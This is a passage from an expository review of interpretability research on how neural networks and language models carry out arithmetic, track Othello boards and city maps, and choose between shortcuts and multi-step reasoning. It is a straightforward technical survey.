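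*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

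Most of the networks' circles don't match a divisor of n (a prime such as 59 has none to match), so their neurons can't sort numbers by exact remainder. Instead, each neuron is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. They prove that if first-layer neurons respond to numbers in simple waves, each active neuron picks out an approximate coset containing the right answer. The overlap between several of these sets can then single out the answer.

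They also calculate how many circles this takes. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other candidate by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If we set ρ to 0.5 and δ to 0.1, four circles are enough for n = 113, and six are enough when n is ten times larger. In the networks McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The exceptions were networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs, which used every available frequency. The researchers don't know why.

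Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how detailed our definition of "algorithm" is. The result about neurons matters more to the debate about heuristics. A neuron that is active for an approximate coset and favours the answers in it fits the definition of a heuristic. Someone who examined these networks one neuron at a time could write a rule for each neuron and conclude that there was no general method.

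### Circles in language models

Unlike the small networks, which learned a single circular task, language models learn from text on every subject, and ordinary sums don't wrap around to 0. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) still found, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, that language models use circles to add. A *Fourier feature* tracks a number's position on a circle of a fixed period. A circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and one of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. In their account, MLP layers mainly use circles with large periods to approximate the size of the answer, and attention layers mainly use circles with small periods to work out properties such as whether the answer is even.

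Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, one of the four models Nikankin and colleagues studied, represents numbers on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only the activity that tracked these circles and the size of the number, the model could still do much of its addition. They proposed that GPT-J adds using the clock method.

These accounts resemble the one for Claude, in which one path computes the rough size of the sum and another computes its last digit. But a circle in a model's activity could be a by-product of how it represents numbers, and the model might add them in some other way. To rule this out, researchers needed to find the parts that do the adding and intervene on them.

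### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months as a circle of twelve, but the model does not find the answer by moving six steps around this circle from August.

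The pattern of errors was one clue. The model was always right when the month's number and the number of months to add totaled 12 or less, as in three months after June, but it was right only 55% of the time when they totaled more than 12. On a circle of twelve, going past December should be no harder than any other step. The researchers also looked for a twelve-month circle at the position where the model produces its answer. They couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was already there after layer 18.

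To study layer 18, the researchers used a more precise form of activation patching. They trained a procedure to find a small part of the residual stream, at most 16 of its 4,096 dimensions, that carried one piece of information, then copied only that part from one run into another. When they replaced either the month or the number of months to add immediately before the layer's MLP neurons, the model gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. Immediately after those neurons, replacing the month mostly stopped working, but replacing the combined result worked. They saw a similar change in the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

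This shows where the model combines the numbers, but not whether the result for "six months after August" is 14 or already "February". To find out, the researchers copied the result from month questions into runs on unrelated sums. If the result was 14, the model should then answer 14. Over 60% of these interventions produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. None made the model answer with a month. Copying from questions with the same answer also produced different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March.

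Feucht and colleagues suggest a reason for the extra 100. Sums of months are always small, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit, and the copied activity then doesn't specify it.

Copying also worked in the other direction: putting the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months tended to make the model answer February. For months, this succeeded about as often as the model normally answered such questions correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of question. The sum is therefore a composed intermediate state, much like the carry in the schoolbook adder.

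Some of the best evidence that the model calculates a sum comes from questions it answered incorrectly. For example, it gave the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, because October is month 10, the sum is 30, and 30 is six more than the 24 months in two years. When the researchers copied the model's activity from questions it had answered incorrectly into plain addition problems, they recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In many of these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. If it had only retrieved a month for each question, there would be no reason to expect the correct sum in its activity.

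### Working out 8 + 6

The model does not seem to calculate 14 all at once. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the interpretability company behind the study, describes several small additions that happen in parallel, one on each circle:

- Period 2: 0 + 0 = 0, so the sum is even.
- Period 5: 3 + 1 = 4.
- Period 10: 8 + 6 = 14, which is at position 4.
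- Period 20: 8 + 6 = 14.

We can use the score from the small networks to see how these results single out 14. Each circle of period T gives a candidate c a score of cos(2π(14 − c)/T). This is a simplification, because Llama may not weight every circle equally.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 13 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
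| 12 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The smaller circles do most to separate 14 from its neighbours, and the circle of period 20 separates it from 4. None of the four can separate 14 from 34, because the two numbers are 20 apart. Adding circles of period 50 and 100 breaks this tie by raising the total for 14 to 6 and lowering the total for 34 to 3.5.

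Circles with smaller periods help separate neighbouring numbers, even though a circle of period 100 has a different position for every number from 0 to 99. On the period-100 circle, 13 and 14 are so close together that 13 would score 0.998, and small errors in the model's activity could easily reverse 14's narrow lead. Feucht and colleagues tested this by switching off the two neurons for period 2. The model then gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when they should have been even, or the reverse.

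### Twenty-eight neurons

Those two neurons belong to a group of 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in that layer. Feucht and colleagues chose them because they write strongly to the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. The neurons form separate clusters for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours belong to this group, except one for hours.

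The researchers ran two ablations. On plain sums of numbers up to 100, switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. On questions about adding up to twelve months, the first ablation reduced accuracy from 81% to 37%, and the second reduced it to 78%.

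These results show that the 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. The researchers left the rest of the model running, so the results don't show that these neurons can add by themselves. Other layers still had to bring the two numbers together and turn the sum into an answer. The 24% that remained after the first ablation also suggests that other parts of the model can do some of the adding.

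Each neuron in Llama computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. This helps with the circle method, which needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and avoids the restriction on neurons that only add their inputs. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first value responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and the second responds to numbers of hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

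This neuron makes more sense alongside the other neurons for period 5 than on its own, where it looks like one entry in a small lookup table (remainder 0 plus remainder 1). Each neuron for period 5 adds an arrow to the circle. The neuron's value fixes the arrow's direction, and its activity sets the arrow's length and can reverse its direction. The six arrows add up to one that points roughly at the correct remainder, so no neuron has to represent that remainder by itself.

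The team also tried to control the model's answers by changing its positions on the circles. They located the circles using only plain sums, then changed the positions while the model answered questions about months. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these changes had the intended effect, which is good evidence that the model uses the same circles for both tasks. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". Goodfire calls the picture "compelling, but incomplete".

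Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but they don't claim to know how it numbers the days. The results for sums fit best if Monday is 5, while the direct changes to the circles worked best with Saturday as 0.

### Are the circles a rival to the rules?

Many of the heuristics from the previous section look like parts of this calculation. A neuron for even results could belong to the circle of period 2, and one for a particular last digit to the circle of period 10. A neuron for a broad range of results could belong to a circle with a long period, since it would be active along one stretch of that circle. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found also fit, because the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 carry information only about the units digit.

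This is an inference from the kinds of pattern involved. The two studies used slightly different versions of Llama and chose their neurons differently. A direct test would check how many of the neurons labelled as heuristics for addition write to the circles.

Even if most of them do, the two accounts would still disagree about whether the model has a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that it has a bag of heuristics instead. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that work together to add hours and months as well as plain numbers, and that produce a sum for later layers to use. That is a general procedure for addition, though not the one taught in school, at least over the limited range of numbers in the study.

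Other parts of the bag-of-heuristics account still hold. Each circle provides only partial information about the answer, the circles have no fixed order, and the model combines them by adding their contributions. Rules also remain a reasonable description of single neurons, but the circles explain more. They show why a neuron has its pattern and why the same neuron is useful for both months and sums, which nobody would have predicted from a list of rules about three-digit numbers.

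### What the circles leave unexplained

This case for a shared calculation covers only addition, because Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction or questions such as which month is four months before July. Subtraction should be an easy extension, since it only requires turning the other way. For 226 − 68, moving back eight steps from position 6 on the circle of period 10 would lead to position 8, which is the right last digit. But Nikankin and colleagues found that the operators share only some of their important neurons, so we can't assume that the 28 addition neurons also subtract.

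*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that multiplies numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The paper reports that a small set of circles appears, as with addition, when the numbers are arranged as powers of a single number, because multiplying powers only requires adding their exponents. Earlier work had suggested that multiplication required a messier method than addition, with no such set of circles.

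A smaller case uses only remainders after dividing by 7, so 3² gives 2 and 3⁴ gives 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same as the ordinary product, 8.

This trick doesn't explain how a language model multiplies ordinary numbers. The trick wouldn't work on a circle of period 10, because the powers of a single number can't produce all ten last digits. Even if it did, the model would still need to estimate the size of the product.

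Some of the rules don't fit the circles either. The neuron for multiples of 8 in the previous section matches none of the six periods of Llama's addition neurons, and some division neurons respond to unrelated results that no single circle would group together. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which don't correspond to a fixed period. Models may well use circles for part of their arithmetic and separate heuristics for the rest.

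Even in the month questions, only the first half of the calculation is clear. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model gets from 14 to February. It doesn't seem to have a reliable general method for finding remainders, because it did badly when they asked for remainders directly. Its accuracy on months was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. It may have memorised which month goes with each number, less reliably for larger numbers, in which case it would work out the sum and then look up the month.

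## Can rules of thumb build an internal model of a game board or a city?

When Llama answered questions about months, it computed a single number and then used it. Othello-GPT, a much smaller transformer, seems to compute the contents of a whole game board before it predicts a move. It also seems to rely on many local rules, which makes it a good test of whether a bag of heuristics can build a composed intermediate state. A related dispute, about a model of taxi routes, concerns how to tell whether a model contains an accurate map when its behaviour is unreliable.

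### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each.

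In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one square, such as C4, and the model had to predict the next token. It wasn't given the rules, a picture of the board or a list of which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

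The model can't have done this by memorising whole games. The researchers trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%. Some test boards may have come up in training anyway, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The model could still be using local rules that apply in many games.

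### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. More flexible probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a flexible probe might compute the board state on its own rather than read it from the model's activity.

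Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent) instead of black or white. This coding suits the task because the same rules apply to whichever player moves next.

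Some of the board can be predicted without tracking changes of colour, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that uses who played on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. Here too, the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the squares are coded as mine or yours.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They might change E6 from white to black by adjusting the activity at the latest move until the probe classified E6 as black. Later layers bring in information about the old board from earlier moves, so they repeated the adjustment at each layer up to the last. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the edits included boards that no ordinary game could reach. The model couldn't have learned from its training games what usually follows such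 a board, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from the board it represents.

The result doesn't seem to depend on a particular model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They linked the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models. This makes it more likely that an internal board is a natural solution to the task, but it doesn't explain how a model computes one.

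### One rule about one line of squares

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager tried to find out how Othello-GPT builds its internal model of the game board. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact method.

A note from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule in detail. It concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, which are next to one another in a line:

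*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

The reason for the rule is that a disc on A4 often traps discs along this line. The trapped discs then belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move.

The model carries out the rule in its first two layers. A neuron in the first layer is active when the latest move is A4, and it helps to activate a neuron in the second layer that writes "yours" for the other three squares. If B4 is still empty, a different first-layer neuron prevents this. Three attention heads supply the information this neuron needs by carrying a signal forward from the turn when someone played B4.

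The rule is sometimes wrong, because a disc on A4 may trap discs in another direction. In 13 of the 50 games in the note, B4 or C4 did not belong to the opponent after the move on A4. One of the two squares was empty in six of these games, and the second-layer neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the squares belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron was active and pushed the model's internal board towards the wrong answer.

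Later layers corrected this error in all seven games, by the fifth layer at the latest. In one game, the probe assigned C4 to the opponent after the second layer, gave an unclear result after the third, and assigned it to the correct player after the fourth. We would expect this if the model combines many rules that are usually but not always correct.

In the note's most detailed example, the rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change in how the model represents C4 between the first two layers. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line towards "yours" also contribute. The idea that the model builds its whole board from rules like this one is an extrapolation.

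The rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for separate places, whereas a person would learn one rule about trapping discs and apply it everywhere. This suggests that the model has no general method, though a general method carried out in parallel might look much the same.

### From the board to a legal move

Once the model has computed the state of the board, it has to find the legal moves. A move is legal if the square is empty and an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns. A corner square has 18 of them, for example, because a line can run in three directions and contain from one to six of the opponent's discs.

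They found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns, where every pattern in a group makes the same move legal. Each neuron had an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 boards, where a score of 1 means the neuron is active for every board that contains one of its patterns and for no others. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of all the patterns at this threshold, and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

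These matches are much more precise than those for arithmetic neurons, where Nikankin and colleagues allowed up to 40% exceptions. In most of the later layers, however, switching off a pattern neuron lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. This is a noticeable but small difference, since the model learned from random games and should give each of ten legal moves a probability of about 10%.

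Switching off a pattern neuron in the last layer *raised* the probability of its move by an average of 15 percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have made too likely, because training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes many early circuits that together compute one model of the board, and many later circuits that each use it. This is an important difference from the imaginary rule machine, whose rules' outputs were combined only on the scoreboard. In Othello-GPT, early rules together determine which player owns C4, and later neurons respond to C4 as part of a larger pattern. Those neurons don't depend on which early rules determined the owner, or on the order of moves that led there. The board is therefore a composed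 intermediate state, even though no single rule computes it.

The two stages overlap. The model's representation of the board is mostly settled by about the sixth of its eight layers, but the model already favours some legal moves before then. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is a cruder but useful clue to which moves are legal. For instance, nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

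A bag of heuristics might also explain why the model isn't perfect. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. The top prediction can still be legal when the total is high, so the figure doesn't conflict with the very low error rate. Late boards have longer histories of flips, which gives imperfect rules more chances to go wrong, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

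### Keeping only the neurons that fit the rules

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's thesis project, tested more strictly whether single neurons can be read as rules. It defined rules for when discs should flip, each specifying a square that the opponent owns, a direction, and the number of discs to flip before reaching that square. It then matched neurons to these rules by comparing the neurons' activity when a rule applied and when it didn't.

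For each move, the author worked out which rules applied, kept the matching neurons and replaced every other neuron's activity with its average. If the rules described the neurons well, the model should still have flipped the right discs. It did no better than with every neuron's activity replaced by its average, except in later layers, where the matching was so loose that many neurons were kept.

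The author calls this "mild evidence against" the view that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, which seems about right. The author tested only one family of rules, matched neurons to them loosely, and mentions a possible bug in the code. The test was also more demanding than the ablations in the arithmetic study. Nikankin and colleagues showed that a model needs the neurons that match its rules, while this author tested whether such neurons are enough by themselves. They could easily be necessary but not sufficient, especially if the one rule that researchers have traced in detail explains less than a quarter of a change.

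The thesis also found a process that isn't specific to one part of the board. Attention heads copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc flipped. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At move 19, attention retrieved D3's flip to black at move 16, which corrected the colour. A simplified version of this process matched 81.8% of the colours that the attention layers wrote. The author calls it a rough approximation, but it suggests that local rules for flipping discs work alongside a more general way of tracking their colours.

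### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model can make legal moves reliably without containing an accurate picture of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without keeping track of anything.

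The researchers then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time.

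Vafa and colleagues therefore devised harder tests. In one, they took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same onward journeys after both, as a model with a consistent map should. In another, they sometimes replaced the model's move with a random legal one, like a detour, and checked whether it could still complete a valid route. They ran the same tests on Othello-GPT and on a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games.

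| Model | Pairs of routes or games treated alike | Valid results with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 8% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 5% | 3% |
| Taxi, random routes | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 97% |

Lin and colleagues examined the Othello-GPT in the last row. Whatever mixture of rules it uses, it responds to a board in nearly the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. The championship version has the same design but fails completely. The difference probably comes from the training data, because there were far fewer championship games and skilled players avoid many legal moves.

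The taxi model trained on random routes did much better than the other two taxi models, but its routes implied a very strange street map. The researchers generated 6,400 routes with the model and drew the streets they would require, adding a false street only when a route didn't fit the real map. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers then added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that occasional random mistakes didn't fully explain the model's map.

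### A better map inside the model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the model trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction in its activity for each intersection, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the model's representation of the taxi's position, changing it to a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 test cases, the model chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time. It never made that turn without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they inserted random intersections instead.

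They also tested whether the model represents the streets between intersections. When they inserted an intersection and gave the model a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

Even a perfect navigator needs thousands of separate facts about which street leads where, because a street map doesn't follow from a general rule. The question is whether the model combines these facts. On rides of about 30 moves, Beckmann and colleagues removed information about the taxi's earlier positions, and their accuracy in reading its current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Removing the signals for the earlier turns made little difference. The model therefore seems to compute each position from earlier ones, as a composed intermediate state, instead of working it out again from the whole list of turns.

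The model makes illegal turns because it has to fit thousands of intersections into a limited number of dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. If the signal for the correct intersection is weak, noise can make a wrong one more active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the correct intersection. Many of these errors don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

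The serious mistakes are most common on long journeys. Training routes typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of the test but 57.4% of the failures. Random mistakes may have produced a better map because each one changes a single turn in an otherwise correct route, while a model that has lost track of its position may continue from the wrong intersection.

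### Does the reply succeed?

For the model with random routes, the reply makes a good case that an accurate map and unreliable navigation can coexist. Its best evidence concerns the test with two routes to the same intersection. In 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the model's activity after both routes. When they kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the pass rate fell from 98.3% to 16.7%. The test was therefore detecting mistakes later in the journey, not confusion about where the two routes had led.

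Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call this kind of failure "misrecruitment", meaning that the model has an accurate map but applies it to the wrong place. They wrote the reply with a third researcher, so their paper is not independent support for it.

The repairs only partly worked. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a severe version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for treating pairs of routes alike rose from 0.524 to 0.691. If the model's only problem were losing track of the current intersection, a complete repair should have brought all three figures close to 100%. This repair left the noise in place, so it may have been too weak, but the model could also have other faults.

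The two teams also mean different things by recovering a map. For Vafa and colleagues, a model recovers the map only if it can produce all the valid routes and no others. The taxi model still fails by that standard, which matters for anyone who wants to use it for navigation. But failing doesn't show whether the fault lies in the map or in how the model uses it. Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller models trained on random routes had similarly accurate maps but lost track of their location less often, which supports treating map errors and errors in using the map as separate problems.

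The reply doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes have an internal map of the city. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other, and their probes for streets also did badly. Vafa and colleagues had read the current intersection from both models more than 90% of the time, so the low figures may partly reflect differences in method. Still, nobody has yet found an accurate street map in either model. Both represent the direction of the destination, which may help them find short routes without an accurate map.

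## When does a network take a shortcut instead of chaining steps?

The two versions of Othello-GPT had the same design, but only the one trained on random games responded consistently to the same board, so what a network learns depends partly on its training. Researchers have trained many small networks to find out when they learn to chain steps and when they learn a shortcut instead.

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without tracking what makes them right. It fails when the inputs change so that the rule no longer matches the right answer. Not every heuristic is a shortcut in this sense. For example, the rule that 226 − 68 must end in 8 follows from how subtraction works, so it holds whenever a number ending in 8 is subtracted from a larger number ending in 6.

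### Overlapping words and actors' names

A well-known early example comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied four models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without working out who paid whom, by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But this rule also answers yes, wrongly, when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

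The word-overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong answer for only 261, so training put little pressure on the models to learn anything better. Another crude rule, about negation, could handle 133 of those 261. BERT did well on ordinary test questions, but when the second sentence merely swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it got 0% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

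BERT's design probably wasn't the main problem, since BERT did well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects. The models also made fewer of these mistakes when McCoy and colleagues added training examples that broke the rule.

A more recent experiment shows that a model can learn a shortcut from very few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another actor's name into some of the negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, a misleading name reduced the model's accuracy on test reviews from 77% to 44%. When 1% contained them, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

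The researchers used a form of activation patching to find the shortcut inside the model. The first MLP layer adds information at the position of the name, and a few attention heads near the end of the model copy it to the final position, where it favours one of the two labels. When the researchers copied only this circuit's activity into positive reviews with a neutral name, it reproduced 57% of the harm the misleading name had done, so the circuit is a large part of the shortcut but not all of it.

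### Two routes to Austin

The film model still classified most ordinary reviews correctly, so it must also have learned something about how reviewers express praise and complaint. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour Austin. Queloz and Beckmann point out that there is also a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The direct route is a shortcut because it bypasses the reason Austin is the right answer, which is that Dallas is in Texas.

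To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features for California became active. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states.

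These results are good evidence that Texas is a composed intermediate state, which Claude derives from Dallas and then uses to find the capital. They don't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They sometimes had to activate them more strongly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

One model can contain both a shortcut and a chain of steps, so we need to know what makes training strengthen one or the other. Testing this by retraining Claude many times would be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on invented tasks.

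### Training long after memorising

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to chain two facts. They invented 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, similar to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on some of the two-step facts that follow from them, such as the year Barack's wife was born. Then they tested it on two-step facts it hadn't seen.

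After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned more than 99% of its training examples, but its best score on new two-step questions was 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many training steps on the same examples, it answered nearly all the new questions correctly.

This late improvement is another case of grokking. Queloz and Beckmann recount that a researcher discovered grokking after returning from holiday and finding that a small network left training on modular addition could solve new problems.

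Wang and colleagues also found that, even before grokking, their network's middle layers contained the intermediate answer (Michelle, in the example). A probe would have detected it, but changing it had very little effect on the output, so the network was probably linking each whole question to a memorised answer. During grokking, this effect became much stronger as the upper layers learned to use the intermediate answer to look up the second fact.

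They explain the switch by the number of facts each method has to store. In one of the main experiments, the training data contained 40,000 basic facts (2,000 × 20) and about 274,000 two-step facts. A network that memorises everything has to store all 314,000 or so. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 80,000 in all, with one copy in its lower layers for the first step and one in its upper layers for the second. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also included *weight decay*, which continually pushes the network's weights towards zero and so favours the method that stores fewer facts. When the researchers strengthened weight decay, grokking happened sooner.

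The explanation also predicts that the ratio of two-step facts to basic facts should matter, because each additional two-step fact gives a network that memorises more to store but hardly affects one that chains steps. The experiments confirmed this. With 18 two-step facts for every basic fact instead of about 7, the network got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished learning its training examples. Adding more data without changing the ratio had no such effect.

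Even after two million training steps, however, the network never learned to chain the basic facts that the researchers had kept out of all the two-step examples. Training had not rewarded it for storing a second copy of these facts in its upper layers, where the second step needed them. It did much better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older, because it could look up both ages in the same lower layers.

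### Steps in order and out of order

The order in which problems present their steps can also make a difference. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions, such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b.

The network had to give the value of c immediately, without writing out a or b. All the arithmetic was modulo 23.

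When every problem listed its steps in order, the network learned to solve the problems almost perfectly. After training on problems with up to five steps, it solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Patching showed that it computed a result at the end of each step, then used that result in later layers to compute the next step. When the researchers prevented each position from reading anything before its own step, the network could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once they let each position read the previous step as well. The values of a and b were therefore composed intermediate states.

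The researchers then trained a network on the same problems with the steps shuffled. It got only about 40% of five-step problems right, and its mistakes followed a pattern. It had trouble with steps such as b = 3 − a, which subtract a variable. These are its scores on problems that listed the steps in order:

| Length of problem | No variables subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
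| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Guessing would score about 4%, so the network did no better than chance on five-step problems that subtracted two or more variables.

Lin and colleagues think that this network combined the numbers directly. In the example above, it can get the right answer, 9, by computing 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, without working out a or b. But if the middle step is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 both have to be subtracted, and the network can only get this right if it keeps track of which numbers belong to a.

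The shortcut was unreliable even on the kind of problem the network trained on, because a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable. Only about a third of five-step problems had no such step. The network probably learned the shortcut because training failed to find anything better, not because the shortcut was good enough.

Lin and colleagues also describe the first network's method as a kind of shortcut, because it could rely on each variable coming from the step before. This makes the method less flexible, but the network still chained steps, because it computed the intermediate results and used them.

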